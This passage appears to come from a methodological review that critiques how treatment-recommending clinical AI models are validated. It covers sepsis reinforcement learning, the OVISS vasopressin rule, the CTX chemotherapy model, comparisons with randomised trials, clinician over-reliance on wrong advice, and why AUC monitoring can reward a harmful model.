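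The weights can also become extremely large. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020), which describes a successor called AI Clinician II, limited each patient's weight only to between $10^{-30}$ and $10^{10}$, so one patient could outweigh all the others combined.

Some papers plot mortality against the gap between the dose a model recommends and the dose the patient received. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports lower mortality when the gap is small and suggests that following the model could improve survival. But a model that recommended an ordinary dose for everyone would probably produce the same pattern, because doctors give extreme doses mainly to the sickest patients.

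### Vasopressin timing: the OVISS study

Doctors first treat septic shock, which is sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure, with norepinephrine. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) asked the narrower question of when to add a second drug, vasopressin. They used reinforcement learning to develop a rule for deciding each hour whether to add it. They developed the rule on 3,608 patients in California and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

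The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of the external patients, while doctors started it in 31%. It would also have started the drug at a lower norepinephrine dose than doctors did (median 0.20 against 0.37 µg/kg/min). The adjusted odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when care matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91).

Large external datasets and a single yes-or-no decision make OVISS stronger than most earlier work, but the result is fragile. It was no longer significant when the researchers used two-hour periods or weighted every part of the reward equally. Reducing $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.95 changed the odds ratio to 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11). The E-value was only 1.46, and the records did not include the source of infection or when doctors controlled it.

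One check for confounding tested whether following the rule was associated with death in odd rather than even time periods. Severity of illness is not obviously linked to odd or even periods, so the analysis could pass this check despite serious confounding. Another check tested a rule of starting vasopressin two hours after shock began, and found no benefit (odds ratio 1.10, 0.94 to 1.30). Kalimouttou and colleagues treat this as a negative control, but vasopressin at two hours could affect survival. The result is more useful as a comparison with a simple policy, and it does not support giving everyone early vasopressin.

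Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, raise further objections. The algorithm bases each decision on 14 current measurements and has little information about trends, so it may treat a patient whose lactate is falling like one whose lactate is rising. It subtracts 20 points for a death and adds one for a reduction in norepinephrine, so 20 hourly reductions could cancel out a death. Discounting makes this worse, because with $\gamma = 0.99$ a death 120 hours later subtracts only about six points at the first decision. Murray and colleagues also consider the simple clinical rules used for comparison too conservative. One applied only when norepinephrine exceeded 0.7 µg/kg/min, for example, and they suggest a threshold of 0.25.

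They report that randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs show at most a small effect on mortality (risk ratio 0.95, 0.87 to 1.04). A separate doubly robust analysis, *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock*, found that adding vasopressin early made no significant difference to mortality in either of two databases that OVISS had also used. Trials that average over all patients could still miss a benefit of good timing. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes the VASSPR trial, which should help to settle whether timing matters. It compares starting vasopressin at norepinephrine-equivalent doses of 0.1 and 0.4 µg/kg/min in 13 hospitals, with 28-day mortality as the main outcome.

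### Tests a reviewer should ask for

A study should report the effective sample size and the number of deaths for every plan it compares, before any limits on the weights. In the vancomycin example, the effective sample size is 364 for the 560 patients who stayed on the drug and 235 for the 320 who never received it. The main text of OVISS gives no effective sample size, although its rule involves up to 120 hourly decisions.

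Reviewers also need to know how often doctors' choices agreed with the plan, both at each decision and over the whole course. Even if doctors agree with a rule in 95% of hours, only about 0.2% of patients would be treated according to it for five full days if the disagreements are random. In OVISS, 2,362 patients received vasopressin at some point and would also have received it under the rule, but only 338 of them (14%) started it in the recommended hour. The study should show which patients account for the disagreement, because the advice is least certain for them.

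The analyst should repeat the analysis with shorter and longer time steps. With long steps, the model can confuse cause and effect. For example, if a doctor starts a drug at 9:10 and the blood pressure for that hour is an average up to 10:00, the drug's effect may enter the model as a reason for giving it. Shorter steps reduce this problem but add decisions, so fewer patients follow any complete plan. If the advice changes with the step length, as the evidence for OVISS did, it is not ready to guide treatment.

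Finally, doctors should review the recommended plans for individual patients, including some who died, as *Trajectory Inspection* (2020) proposes. They should look for advice that no one would follow, such as continuing vancomycin while the kidneys fail, and for sudden changes of dose without a change in the patient. The developer should also evaluate some deliberately bad plans in the same way. If leaving critically ill patients untreated scores better than actual care, a high score for the recommended plan is not evidence that the plan is good.

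## Checking predictions against randomised trials

Where a randomised trial has compared the same treatments, developers can run their model on the trial's patients and check its predictions against the trial's results. Random assignment removes confounding from the treatment comparison, but the check is of little use unless the developers compare the right figures.

### What agreement with a trial can show

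Suppose a trial finds that treatment A raises five-year survival by 8 percentage points. One model predicts a gain of 8 points for every patient. Another predicts a gain of 20 points for half the patients and a loss of 4 points for the rest. Both predictions average 8 points, so both match the trial result. If A helps everyone equally, doctors who followed the second model would withhold it from half their patients, and four fewer patients in every hundred would survive five years than if all were treated.

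Checking the calibration of predicted benefit within the trial would reveal the second model's error. If the analyst split the patients into halves by predicted benefit, both halves would show a gain of about 8 points, but the model predicted a gain of 20 points in one half and a loss of 4 in the other.

| Comparison made in the trial | Error it can reveal | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted and actual survival in each arm | Wrong forecasts of prognosis | Wrong treatment effects, which barely change a forecast |
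| Predicted and actual average effect | Bias in the same direction for most patients | Errors that cancel out between patients |
| Effect in patients with high and low predicted benefit | Differences in benefit that are false or too large | Errors within each group |

Even the average effect is easy to match when the trial is small, because its confidence interval is wide. If a trial's HR is 0.80 with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 1.07, an HR of 1.05 from patient records lies inside the interval, although it suggests harm and the trial's estimate suggests benefit.

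### How often records and trials agree

Three large projects have compared average treatment effects estimated from patient records with those from trials. *Comparison of Population-Based Observational Studies With Randomized Trials in Oncology* (Soni et al., 2019) matched 350 published comparisons from US cancer databases to 121 trials. The hazard ratio for death estimated from the records fell within the trial's 95% confidence interval in 62% of cases. The records and the trial supported the same conclusion about the treatment in only 40% of cases, which is no better than chance.

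Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of the Use of Cancer Registry Data for Comparative Effectiveness Research*, analysed a US cancer database to imitate 141 trials. When they adjusted for several variables at once, 70% of the hazard ratios fell within the corresponding trial's confidence interval and 46% of the analyses agreed with the trial on statistical significance; using propensity scores did not improve agreement.

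For comparison, an unbiased estimate with the same precision as the trial's would fall within the trial's interval 83% of the time. An unbiased estimate from a very large database would do so nearly 95% of the time, because almost all the error would come from the trial. The shortfall suggests that many of the registry estimates were biased, or that the patients and treatments differed from those in the trials.

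The RCT-DUPLICATE project had better results. In *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, Wang, Schneeweiss and colleagues (2023) used US insurance claims to imitate 32 trials, mostly of drugs for conditions such as diabetes and cardiovascular disease. The correlation between the trlal results and the claims-based results was 0.82. It was 0.93 for the 16 trials whose design the claims data could reproduce closely and 0.53 for the other 16. Wang and colleagues made this split after seeing the results, so the difference probably exaggerates how much a close imitation helps.

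Soni and colleagues found that no feature of the registry studies predicted agreement with the trials, including the method of adjustment and how well the patients matched those in the trial. The type of comparison may explain why agreement was better in RCT-DUPLICATE. Many of its trials compared two drugs in patients who could have taken either. Registry studies often compare treatment with no treatment, or surgery with drugs, and lack the measures of patients' fitness that guide those choices. Even the average effect estimated by a recommender built on registry data therefore needs strong evidence before anyone accepts it.

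### A stroke model that matched the trial's average

*Estimating Individualized Treatment Effects in Acute Ischemic Stroke with Causal Transformation Models* (Herzog, Dürr and colleagues, 2026) used a trial to check a model built on hospital records. The treatment was thrombectomy, in which doctors remove a clot from a blocked artery in the brain. The outcome was whether patients were living independently three months later, not how long they survived.

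They trained the model on 1,275 patients from five European centres and applied it to the 500 patients of MR CLEAN, a randomised trial. These are the shares of trial patients with a good outcome:

| | Without thrombectomy | With thrombectomy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted by the model | 38.3% | 49.1% | 10.8 points |
| Observed in the trial | 19.1% | 32.6% | 13.5 points (5.1 to 21.9) |

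In Herzog and colleagues' study, the model predicted twice as many good outcomes without thrombectomy as occurred in the trial. It was also far too optimistic for treated patients. The two errors largely cancelled out when subtracted to give the average effect, which Herzog and colleagues conclude is consistent with the trial. They call the predictions "slightly over-optimistic", which understates the errors.

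The wrong starting point also made the agreement look closer than it was. The model's figures imply that thrombectomy multiplies the odds of a good outcome by about 1.55, compared with 2.05 in the trial. Starting from the trial's actual rate of 19.1%, multiplying the odds by 1.55 gives 26.8%, a gain of only 7.7 percentage points. That gain would still have passed the check because the trial's interval is so wide.

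The check does not show which patients benefit most. Herzog and colleagues assumed that thrombectomy shifts the log-odds by the same amount in every patient, a cautious choice for a dataset of this size. Predicted benefits therefore differ only because patients start with different chances of recovery, and none can be negative. To test the ranking, they divided the treated patients into five groups by predicted outcome and found that the groups with better predictions did better. This tests prognosis, not treatment benefit, because it includes nobody from the control arm.

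A test of benefit would compare the two arms within each of the five groups. With about 50 patients per arm in each group, the 95% interval for each effect would be about ±17 percentage points. MR CLEAN is therefore too small to show whether the model ranks benefit correctly, unless benefit differs greatly between groups.

### CTX: predicted benefit from chemotherapy

Biswas and colleagues, at the company Ataraxis AI and academic centres, make the bolder claim that CTX, the breast cancer model introduced at the start, identifies which women benefit from adding chemotherapy to hormone therapy. They trained it on 9,141 patients from 12 cohorts and tested it on 1,994 from five others. Like BITES, it has a shared description of the patient, a separate head for each treatment and a balancing penalty, but it predicts a hazard for each time interval, as SurvITE does. Chemotherapy was not randomised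 in any cohort, although one test cohort came from a randomised trial of a different drug.

Biswas and colleagues made the right kind of comparison by splitting the test patients by predicted benefit and comparing treatments within each group, weighting for recorded differences. Among women with a predicted benefit of at least 2 percentage points, the HR for recurrence with chemotherapy was 0.42 (95% interval 0.20 to 0.88). Among the others it was 1.40 (0.77 to 2.57). When they used predicted benefit as a continuous score, the HR for chemotherapy fell by a third with each standard deviation increase. The effect also varied in an unweighted analysis adjusted for age, stage, grade and tumour type (p = 0.002).

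The evidence is weaker than the paper's smallest p-values suggest. Five-year recurrence was 6.3%, so the test set contains at most about 126 recurrences in that period. The paper gives p = 0.00008 for the difference between the two groups' HRs, but the HRs' confidence intervals imply a p-value of about 0.01. The published figure would require the difference to have a standard error no larger than that of the low-benefit group alone. The p-value for the continuous score is consistent with its confidence interval.

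#### Confounding and the choice of outcome

Ordinary confounding by prognosis would not easily produce this pattern, because bias creates a false difference between the groups only if it affects them differently. If doctors gave chemotherapy to women whose tumours looked worse in unrecorded ways, chemotherapy would look less effective in both groups.

One possible explanation is a difference in how consistently women took their hormone tablets, which the model's clinical variables do not include. A high-risk woman who goes without chemotherapy may have refused it, and she may also be more likely to stop the tablets early. Low-risk women normally go without chemotherapy, so doing so is a weaker sign that they will stop the tablets early. Chemotherapy would then look more effective in the high-benefit group even if it worked equally well in both.

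Recorded variables also remained unbalanced after weighting. Biswas and colleagues treat standardised differences below 0.20 as negligible, and many statisticians use a limit of 0.1, but the least balanced variable differed by 0.281. If that variable were a yes-or-no factor present in about half the women, it would be 14 percentage points more common in one treatment group. If it raised recurrence from 4% to 12%, the estimated benefit of chemotherapy would be wrong by 1.1 percentage points, more than half the threshold for high benefit.

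The outcome was recurrence, and death was treated as censoring. This can exaggerate the benefit for older women. It also hides any deaths that chemotherapy causes, because a woman who died of heart failure after chemotherapy would count as having left the study free of recurrence.

Biswas and colleagues did not register an analysis plan. They kept the test cohorts out of training and model selection, but say that the cohorts "were not sequestered from analysis". They could therefore have chosen the threshold, outcome or adjustment method after seeing results. The continuous score lessens the concern about the threshold, but not about the outcome or adjustment method.

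#### The simulated cut in chemotherapy

In the test set, 40.7% of women had chemotherapy and 93.7% were free of recurrence at five years. Biswas and colleagues estimate that giving chemotherapy only to the 10.5% with the highest predicted benefit would have achieved the same five-year rate. This would reduce chemotherapy use by 30 percentage points, or 74% in relative terms. It appears in the paper's abstract as a 30% reduction.

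The figure is less impressive than it sounds, because almost any rule for withholding chemotherapy would look safe in this dataset. Chemotherapy lowered recurrence by only 0.30 points on average in these women, so if doctors had chosen women at random, cutting its use from 40.7% to 10.5% of them would have raised recurrence by about 0.09 points.

A better measure of the model's ranking is how much recurrence would fall if the same amount of chemotherapy were allocated by that ranking. The estimated fall is from 6.3% to 5.4%, or nine fewer recurrences per 1,000 women, again assuming no hidden confounding.

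The simulation compares CTX with past prescribing, not with the best simple policy. Many doctors already use Oncotype DX, a test that calculates a recurrence score from the activity of 21 genes in the tumour. Among women tested, the estimated benefit of chemotherapy was 7.71 points for scores of 26 or more and −1.06 points for lower scores. If these women had the same average benefit as the whole test set, about 15.5% of them would have high scores. Treating only those women would lower recurrence by 1.2 points compared with treating nobody, and CTX should have to improve on that rule.

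Biswas and colleagues compared CTX with Oncotype DX in the same 983 women. The effect of chemotherapy varied with each score (p = 0.001 for CTX and p = 0.025 for Oncotype DX), but comparing these p-values does not test whether one score is better than the other.

They also applied the model unchanged to other cancers and report that it ranked chemotherapy benefit correctly in 8 of 14 types. Tossing a coin for each type would give eight or more correct answers about 40% of the time. In the seven types treated with similar drugs, the model was right five times, and coin tosses would do at least as well 23% of the time.

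### What the TAILORx trial can test

TAILORx is the obvious trial in which to check CTX, because it randomised women with intermediate Oncotype scores (11 to 25) to hormone therapy with or without chemotherapy. The US National Cancer Institute's *TAILORx trial finds most women with early breast cancer do not benefit* reports the main result, that chemotherapy did not help most of them. A model that found a minority who did benefit would be valuable.

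*An AI model identifies chemotherapy benefit*, a companion study by Chan, Tang and colleagues, tests CTX in TAILORx. Biswas and colleagues cite the study in their CTX paper but report none of its results, and their reference has a placeholder instead of a working identifier for the preprint. The title claims success, but it cannot count as evidence without effect sizes and confidence intervals.

When Ataraxis AI launched CTX in March 2026, it announced that the test had been validated in randomised trials as well as in records. But the paper published six months later contains no randomised comparison of chemotherapy. The test is available through a certified US laboratory, according to the trade magazine Clinical Lab Products.

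The companion study should be judged on the randomised women alone, with the 2-point threshold fixed in advance. It should report how many recurrences chemotherapy prevented in each group and whether CTX adds anything to age and menopausal status.

Even TAILORx has limited power to detect differences in benefit between groups. Suppose 6,700 women were randomised and 3% had a recurrence within five years. If CTX split the women into equal halves, the benefits in the two halves would have to differ by about 2.3 percentage points, which is large relative to a 3% recurrence rate, for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Longer follow-up would help because more women would have had a recurrence.

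#### A second model tested in TAILORx

In *Deep Learning on Histopathological Images to Predict Breast Cancer Recurrence Risk*, Shamai, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested a different model, which predicts the Oncotype score from a tumour slide. The TAILORx trial randomly assigned only patients with intermediate scores to receive chemotherapy or not, although Technion, the Israeli university where the researchers developed the model, described the trial as randomly assigning more than 10,000 patients.

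The model classed 12% of women as high-risk, and 71.6% of these had an Oncotype score of 26 or more. TAILORx gave such women chemotherapy without randomising them, so it cannot directly test whether they benefited. Shamai and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on indirect evidence. Earlier studies found that women with high scores benefit from chemotherapy, and nearly all the women the model classed as high-risk had either high scores or scores from 16 to 25, for which TAILORx found some benefit in younger women. This evidence reasonably supports using the slide as a cheaper substitute for the Oncotype test, but it does not show that the model can detect benefit that the Oncotype score does not detect.

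The ASCO Post, an oncology newspaper, reports direct estimates of chemotherapy's effect on disease-free survival. The HR was 0.63 (0.46 to 0.86) in premenopausal women classed as high-risk and 0.94 (0.78 to 1.12) in postmenopausal women classed as low-risk. These groups differ in menopausal status as well as in the model's score. Younger women seemed to benefit more from chemotherapy in TAILORx, so the estimates could differ for that reason alone. Comparing high-risk and low-risk women of the same menopausal status would be informative.

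The first interval is also surprisingly narrow. It implies about 157 events. But at most about 350 women in the whole trial could have been both high-risk by the 26-point cut-off and eligible for randomisation, and only some of them were premenopausal. The analysis probably used a lower cut-off for younger women or included women whose treatment was not randomised.

#### A marker that did separate benefit

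A blood test has produced a clearer result in RxPONDER, a trial similar to TAILORx in women whose cancer had reached the lymph nodes. The test measures anti-Müllerian hormone (AMH), an ovarian hormone that falls as menopause approaches. Targeted Oncology's *AMH Testing Predicts Chemotherapy Benefit in RxPONDER Breast Cancer* (2026) reports that chemotherapy raised five-year invasive disease-free survival by 8.5 percentage points (HR 0.46) among premenopausal women with AMH of at least 10 pg/mL. Women below that level did not benefit. The effect of chemotherapy varied significantly with AMH, which predicted benefit better than age or menopausal status.

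This was a secondary analysis, so another trial should confirm it. It suggests that chemotherapy helps some of these women partly by shutting down their ovaries, an effect that a tumour slide may not show. A model that relies on slides, age and stage could rank tumours well and still miss one of the main reasons benefit varies.

### Training on trials and combining them with records

Developers can also train a model on trial data. They then know the propensity score exactly, so a doubly robust method doesn't have to estimate it. But most trials are too small to show how an effect varies between patients, and dropout can still depend on prognosis.

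The simplest way to combine trials and records is to take the average effect from a trial and the prognosis from records. Suppose a trial gives a hazard ratio of 0.75 for A compared with B, and a model built on records predicts five-year survival under B of 95% for one patient and 50% for another. Raising each figure to the power 0.75 gives 96.2% and 59.5% under A, a gain of 1.2 percentage points for the first patient and 9.5 for the second. The model does not have to estimate a treatment effect from confounded data. The method assumes that the hazard ratio is the same for both patients and throughout follow-up, and it needs an accurate forecast for patients on B, which the stroke model lacked.

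A more ambitious approach uses the trial to correct the effects estimated from records:

$$\hat\tau(x) = \hat\omega(x) - \hat\eta(x),$$

where $\hat\omega$ is the effect estimated from records and $\hat\eta$ is its estimated bias. In a trial with equal arms, the analyst gives each patient a number: 2 if she was alive at five years on A, −2 if she was alive on B, and 0 if she died. These numbers average to the true effect. With survival of 70% and 62%, for example, the average is 0.70 − 0.62 = 0.08. The analyst then fits a simple model of how far $\hat\omega$ differs from these numbers across a few characteristics, and subtracts the result.

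In the earlier example of hidden confounding, a useless treatment appeared to raise survival by 16 points in old patients and lower it by 16 in young ones. A trial would find no effect in either group. Letting the correction vary with age would remove both errors, whereas correcting only the average would change nothing because the average bias was already zero.

A trial can correct only the differences it is large enough to measure. Suppose the records show a gain of 22 points in old smokers and 10 in old non-smokers, two equally large groups, but the trial shows no average gain in old patients. A correction based on age alone subtracts 16 points from both groups, leaving a gain of 6 for smokers and a loss of 6 for non-smokers. The 12-point gap between them still comes entirely from the records, and hidden confounding may have caused all of it.

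Another option is to average the two estimates. Suppose that in one subgroup the estimated benefit is 2 points in the trial, with a standard error of 4, and 10 points in the records, with a standard error of 1. Weighting each estimate by its precision gives 9.5 points, which is close to the estimate from the records alone. If the analyst allows for bias in the records with a standard deviation of 5 points, the combined estimate falls to 5.0, with a standard error of 3.1. That is only modestly more precise than the trial alone, and the answer depends heavily on the assumed bias. Analysts should therefore show the result for several values of the assumed bias and report the trial's estimate separately.

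### Patients the trials left out

A trial's average effect applies to the patients it enrolled. If the effect depends on recorded characteristics, the analyst can recalculate the average for another population. Suppose treatment A adds 8 points for patients under 70 and 2 points for those aged 70 to 80. The average effect is 6.8 points in a trial where 80% of patients are under 70, but 4.4 points in a clinic where 40% are.

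Reweighting a trial's results by age assumes that patients of the same age benefit equally whether or not they joined the trial. Volunteers may be fitter, or treated at more experienced hospitals. Reweighting also can't estimate the effect for patients over 80 if the trial excluded them, because it has no results from that group to reweight.

The trials discussed here all have such gaps. TAILORx cannot measure the benefit of chemotherapy in women with scores of 26 or more, the group that showed the largest benefit in the records used to test CTX. MR CLEAN's patients were about 65 on average, compared with 72 for the thrombectomy patients in the hospital data, and had more severe strokes. OPTIMA, a newer trial, randomised women with breast cancer to standard chemotherapy or to treatment guided by a gene test. It excluded premenopausal women under 40 (CancerNetwork, 2026), so it provides no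 direct evidence for them.

Records are most useful for patients excluded from trials, but estimates for these patients can't be checked against a trial. The best available approach is to imitate the trial first, using only patients who would have been eligible, and to extend the same analysis to excluded patients only if it reproduces the trial's results, including those in important subgroups. For CTX, that would mean checking the estimate for women with Oncotype scores of 11 to 25 against the TAILORx result before relying on the estimate for higher scores. The published figure of −1.06 points for all scores below 26 is compatible with no benefit, but it comes from fewer than 1,000 women. If about 5% of them relapsed, its standard error is at least 1.4 points, so it could not rule out a bias as large as the 2-point threshold.

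## Deciding whether a model may guide treatment

Even a check against a randomised trial uses data from patients whose doctors never saw the model's advice. Once a hospital installs the model, its advice changes which patients receive which treatment, and whether they benefit or are harmed depends on how doctors respond to it.

### How a wrong estimate reaches a patient

Suppose treatment A adds 8 percentage points to every patient's chance of surviving five years, and doctors withhold it when a model predicts a benefit below 3 points. If each prediction has a standard error of 10 points, roughly the precision of the lung cancer estimates by Ghosal and colleagues, the predictions for about 31% of patients will fall below the threshold by chance. As a result, 2.5 more patients in every hundred die within five years than if everyone received A. This harm occurs even without confounding and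 even though the model's predictions are correct on average.

A display that gives only "1.4 points" doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. A doctor who saw "1.4 points, 95% interval −18 to 21" would have little reason to withhold treatment A.

Undertreatment is also harder to notice than overtreatment. A doctor sees when a drug damages a patient's heart and can report it, but if the patient dies of cancer after going without a drug that would have helped, her death looks like the normal course of the disease.

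Forecasts that ignore treatment can cause undertreatment too. British GPs use the QRISK3 model to decide who should take statins. Van Geloven and colleagues point out that its developers ignored statins that people started during follow-up, so some people have a low predicted risk only because similar people took the drug. Suppose such people have an 11% risk without statins, 40% of them start one, and it cuts their risk by a quarter. Their observed risk is then 9.9%, and a doctor who treats only above 10% would withhold the drug.

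*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar danger for groups that have received poor care in the past. An accurate model predicts poor outcomes for them. If doctors conclude from the prediction that treatment is futile, the poor care continues.

### How doctors respond to wrong advice

Developers often assume that a doctor will catch the model's mistakes. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 220 US clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists. Each chose antidepressants for 17 case descriptions, 12 of which came with a recommendation. The clinicians believed that machine learning models had produced the recommendations, but the researchers had written them and made one in three wrong. Five experts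 had rated every drug for every case, from 0 for a poor choice to 1 for the best.

| Recommendation | Clinicians' mean score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.357 |
| Correct | 0.384 |
| Wrong | 0.299 |
| Wrong, with an explanation listing features of the patient's history | 0.262 |

Wrong advice made clinicians' antidepressant choices significantly worse, and correct advice did not significantly improve them. Clinicians averaged 0.356 both with and without the advice, but would have scored 0.667 if they had accepted every recommendation. Their confidence barely changed. The explanations did not help them spot wrong advice, although the study was too small to show that explanations made the choices even worse. The scores measure agreement with experts rather than patients' outcomes, and the low score without advice suggests that psychiatrists often disagree about antidepressants.

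*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), a newer study, used a setup closer to a model that predicts treatment benefit. Doctors decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictitious patients, then saw whether the patient recovered. An AI system had supposedly labelled each patient as having high or low sensitivity to the drug, but the labels were unrelated to its effect. In one experiment, with 105 doctors, the drug raised recovery from 20% to 70% whatever the label. In the other, with 118 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug.

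| | Label: high sensitivity | Label: low sensitivity | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | Same for both |
| Effective drug: doctors' rating of its effect (0–100) | 70 | 51 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% | Same for both |
| Useless drug: doctors' rating of its effect (0–100) | 68 | 47 | 0 |

With the effective drug, these treatment rates imply that about 65% of patients labelled as having high sensitivity recover, compared with 48% of those labelled as having low sensitivity. The false label therefore led to about 17 fewer recoveries per hundred patients in the low-sensitivity group, and the resulting difference in recovery rates seemed to confirm the label.

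The doctors had only the label and the outcomes, and nobody told them whether the system had passed any tests. Some deference was reasonable in that position, as Vinas and colleagues acknowledge. But these doctors saw each result immediately. A cancer doctor may wait five years to find out whether a patient survived, which makes it much harder to learn from experience that the advice is wrong.

Doctors catch blatant errors. In Festor, Nagendran and colleagues' *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), 38 intensive care doctors treated mannequins with sepsis in a simulated ward. They said they would stop 83% of unsafe dose recommendations, or 92% counting the cases in which they asked for senior help. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe ones. The unsafe doses were extreme, and the doctors knew that nobody had yet tested the AI system on new patients.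 An error in predicted benefit, such as 1 point instead of 8, is less obvious than a massive overdose.

Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by a model. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Errors in a predicted treatment effect may be even harder to catch, because a clinician cannot observe a patient's treatment effect the way a radiologist can examine a mammogram.

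Warning people that an AI system can be wrong may help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments with an invented diagnostic task, in which warnings reduced the bias that people picked up from a faulty system. It is unclear how well warnings would work on a busy ward, where doctors see the same one every day.

Doctors' own judgement can be worse than a good rule, so telling them to rely on it is not a complete answer either. *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2020) studied nearly 5,800 US doctors who decided whether to give blood thinners to 113,000 patients with an irregular heartbeat. These drugs prevent strokes but cause bleeding. The study used eight randomised trials to estimate how the effects varied between patients, and found that doctors' departures from the guideline did not follow those differences. Following the guideline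 strictly would have prevented 13% more strokes than the drugs prevented in practice, and the best rule would have prevented 47% more, both without extra bleeding.

These figures assume that the trial results apply to the patients studied and that doctors had no other relevant information. The study is still a fair argument for following well-supported advice, but its estimates came from randomised trials, so it does not support deferring to a model trained on confounded records.

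### A model that harms patients while its accuracy improves

Hospitals often monitor how well a model ranks patients by risk, called its discrimination. For a yes-or-no outcome, the usual measure is the AUC, which is the C-index applied to that outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that the AUC can rise because the model is harming patients.

One example concerns radiotherapy to relieve symptoms in patients with end-stage cancer. A hospital wants to reduce overtreatment, so it uses a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is withholding radiotherapy from the patients it helps most.

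Suppose 500 patients have slow-growing tumours and 500 have faster-growing ones. Radiotherapy does not change survival in patients with slow-growing tumours, but raises it from 20% to 40% in the others.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at six months, slow-growing | 300 of 500 | 300 of 500 |
| Alive at six months, fast-growing | 200 of 500 | 100 of 500 |
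| Total deaths | 500 | 600 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The policy causes 100 extra deaths, and the AUC rises because those deaths occur in the group for which the model predicted poor survival. A manager who looked only at the AUC would conclude that the model was working better.

A model's AUC can also fall when the model helps patients. If the hospital had treated nobody before and had used the model to give radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours, this would have prevented 100 deaths, but the AUC would have fallen from 0.71 to 0.60. The same manager might then have withdrawn the model.

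Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their result for a simple setting in which one yes-or-no characteristic determines the prediction and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. If doctors then treat only the patients with the better forecast, and the treatment harms neither group, the AUC cannot fall. The new policy may be better or worse for patients, depending on the old one. If doctors used to treat everyone, it takes a helpful treatment away from some patients. In simulations, harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1 in some cases, even without extreme treatment effects.

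Calibration of the predicted risk is more informative but easy to misread. In the harmful case, the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survive, while in the beneficial case it predicts 20% survival and 40% survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that stays perfectly calibrated after its introduction has either left treatment unchanged or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. A useful model should therefore lose some calibration after its introduction, and it matters whether survival is higher or lower than predicted.

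The proofs concern models that ignore treatment. A model that correctly predicted survival both with and without radiotherapy would have avoided the mistake. But if hidden confounding had distorted its predictions so that they showed no benefit for fast-growing tumours, doctors would still have withheld radiotherapy from those patients, with the same effect on the AUC.

### Why later records cannot test the advice

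An alternative is to monitor the treatment effect by comparing patients who receive A with those who do not. This comparison becomes harder as more doctors follow the model's advice. Suppose it advises against A for 1,000 patients a year, and about 65% of them survive to the horizon.

| Patients not given A | Patients given A | 95% margin of error for A's effect |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (before the model) | 500 | ±6 points |
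| 950 | 50 | ±14 points |
| 990 | 10 | ±30 points |
| 1,000 | 0 | No estimate possible |

These margins account only for chance. The 50 patients who received A against the advice are also unusual, because their doctors had a reason to overrule the model. If the doctors chose A because these patients looked fitter than their records suggested, A will appear to work even if it does not. Widespread use of the model's advice therefore reduces overlap and worsens hidden confounding.

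Retraining on the new records can make an early error permanent. If the original model wrongly concluded that A does not help patients over 75, few of them will receive A. The retrained network will then have to extrapolate from younger patients or rely on the few over 75 who still received A.

Comparing survival before and after the hospital introduced the model avoids the problem of overlap, but drugs, staff and the mix of patients also change in the meantime. Five-year survival also takes five years to measure. Hospitals should still track how often each subgroup receives each treatment, how often doctors overrule the advice and why, and whether the input data have changed. These checks can reveal a malfunction or a sudden fall in how often patients are treated, but they cannot show that the advice is right.

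### Trials of the tool itself

Random assignment can restore the missing comparison, but what it tests depends on what the researchers randomise.

In a silent trial, the model runs on new patients, but doctors do not see its output. The hospital learns whether the data arrive on time, how often inputs are missing and how often the model's advice differs from current practice. Doctors still choose the treatments, so the new records have the same confounding as the old ones. *From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2024) makes the more general point that prospective validation, which tests a model on future patients, measures its accuracy under current treatment decisions, not the value of changing them.

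After a model goes live, a randomised holdout hides its advice for a random share of patients. If a hospital with 1,000 patients a year holds out 10%, the difference in survival between the two groups has a margin of error of about ±10 points after one year of recruitment and ±4 points after five. Doctors may learn what the model tends to recommend and apply it to the held-out patients, which shrinks the difference.

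A holdout of this kind tests whether showing the advice helps. To test whether the predicted treatment effects are right, researchers have to randomise the treatment itself. They could offer randomisation to patients for whom the model returns "undecided", since the doctor has no clear preference and the model gives no clear recommendation. Such a trial needs consent, and it preserves overlap where the model's evidence is weakest.

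A cluster trial randomises doctors or hospitals to work with or without the model. It measures the whole effect of the tool, including deference, overruling and misuse, and limits how much the advice spreads to the comparison group. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call it the ultimate test of a new treatment policy. It does not validate the individual predictions, because doctors in both groups still choose each patient's treatment. Better survival in the model group also does not show that the individual predictions helped. If doctors underuse treatment A, a model that recommends it to nearly everyone will improve survival, but so would a one-line reminder. Adding a third group of hospitals that use a simple rule would separate the benefit of individual predictions from the benefit of using A more often.

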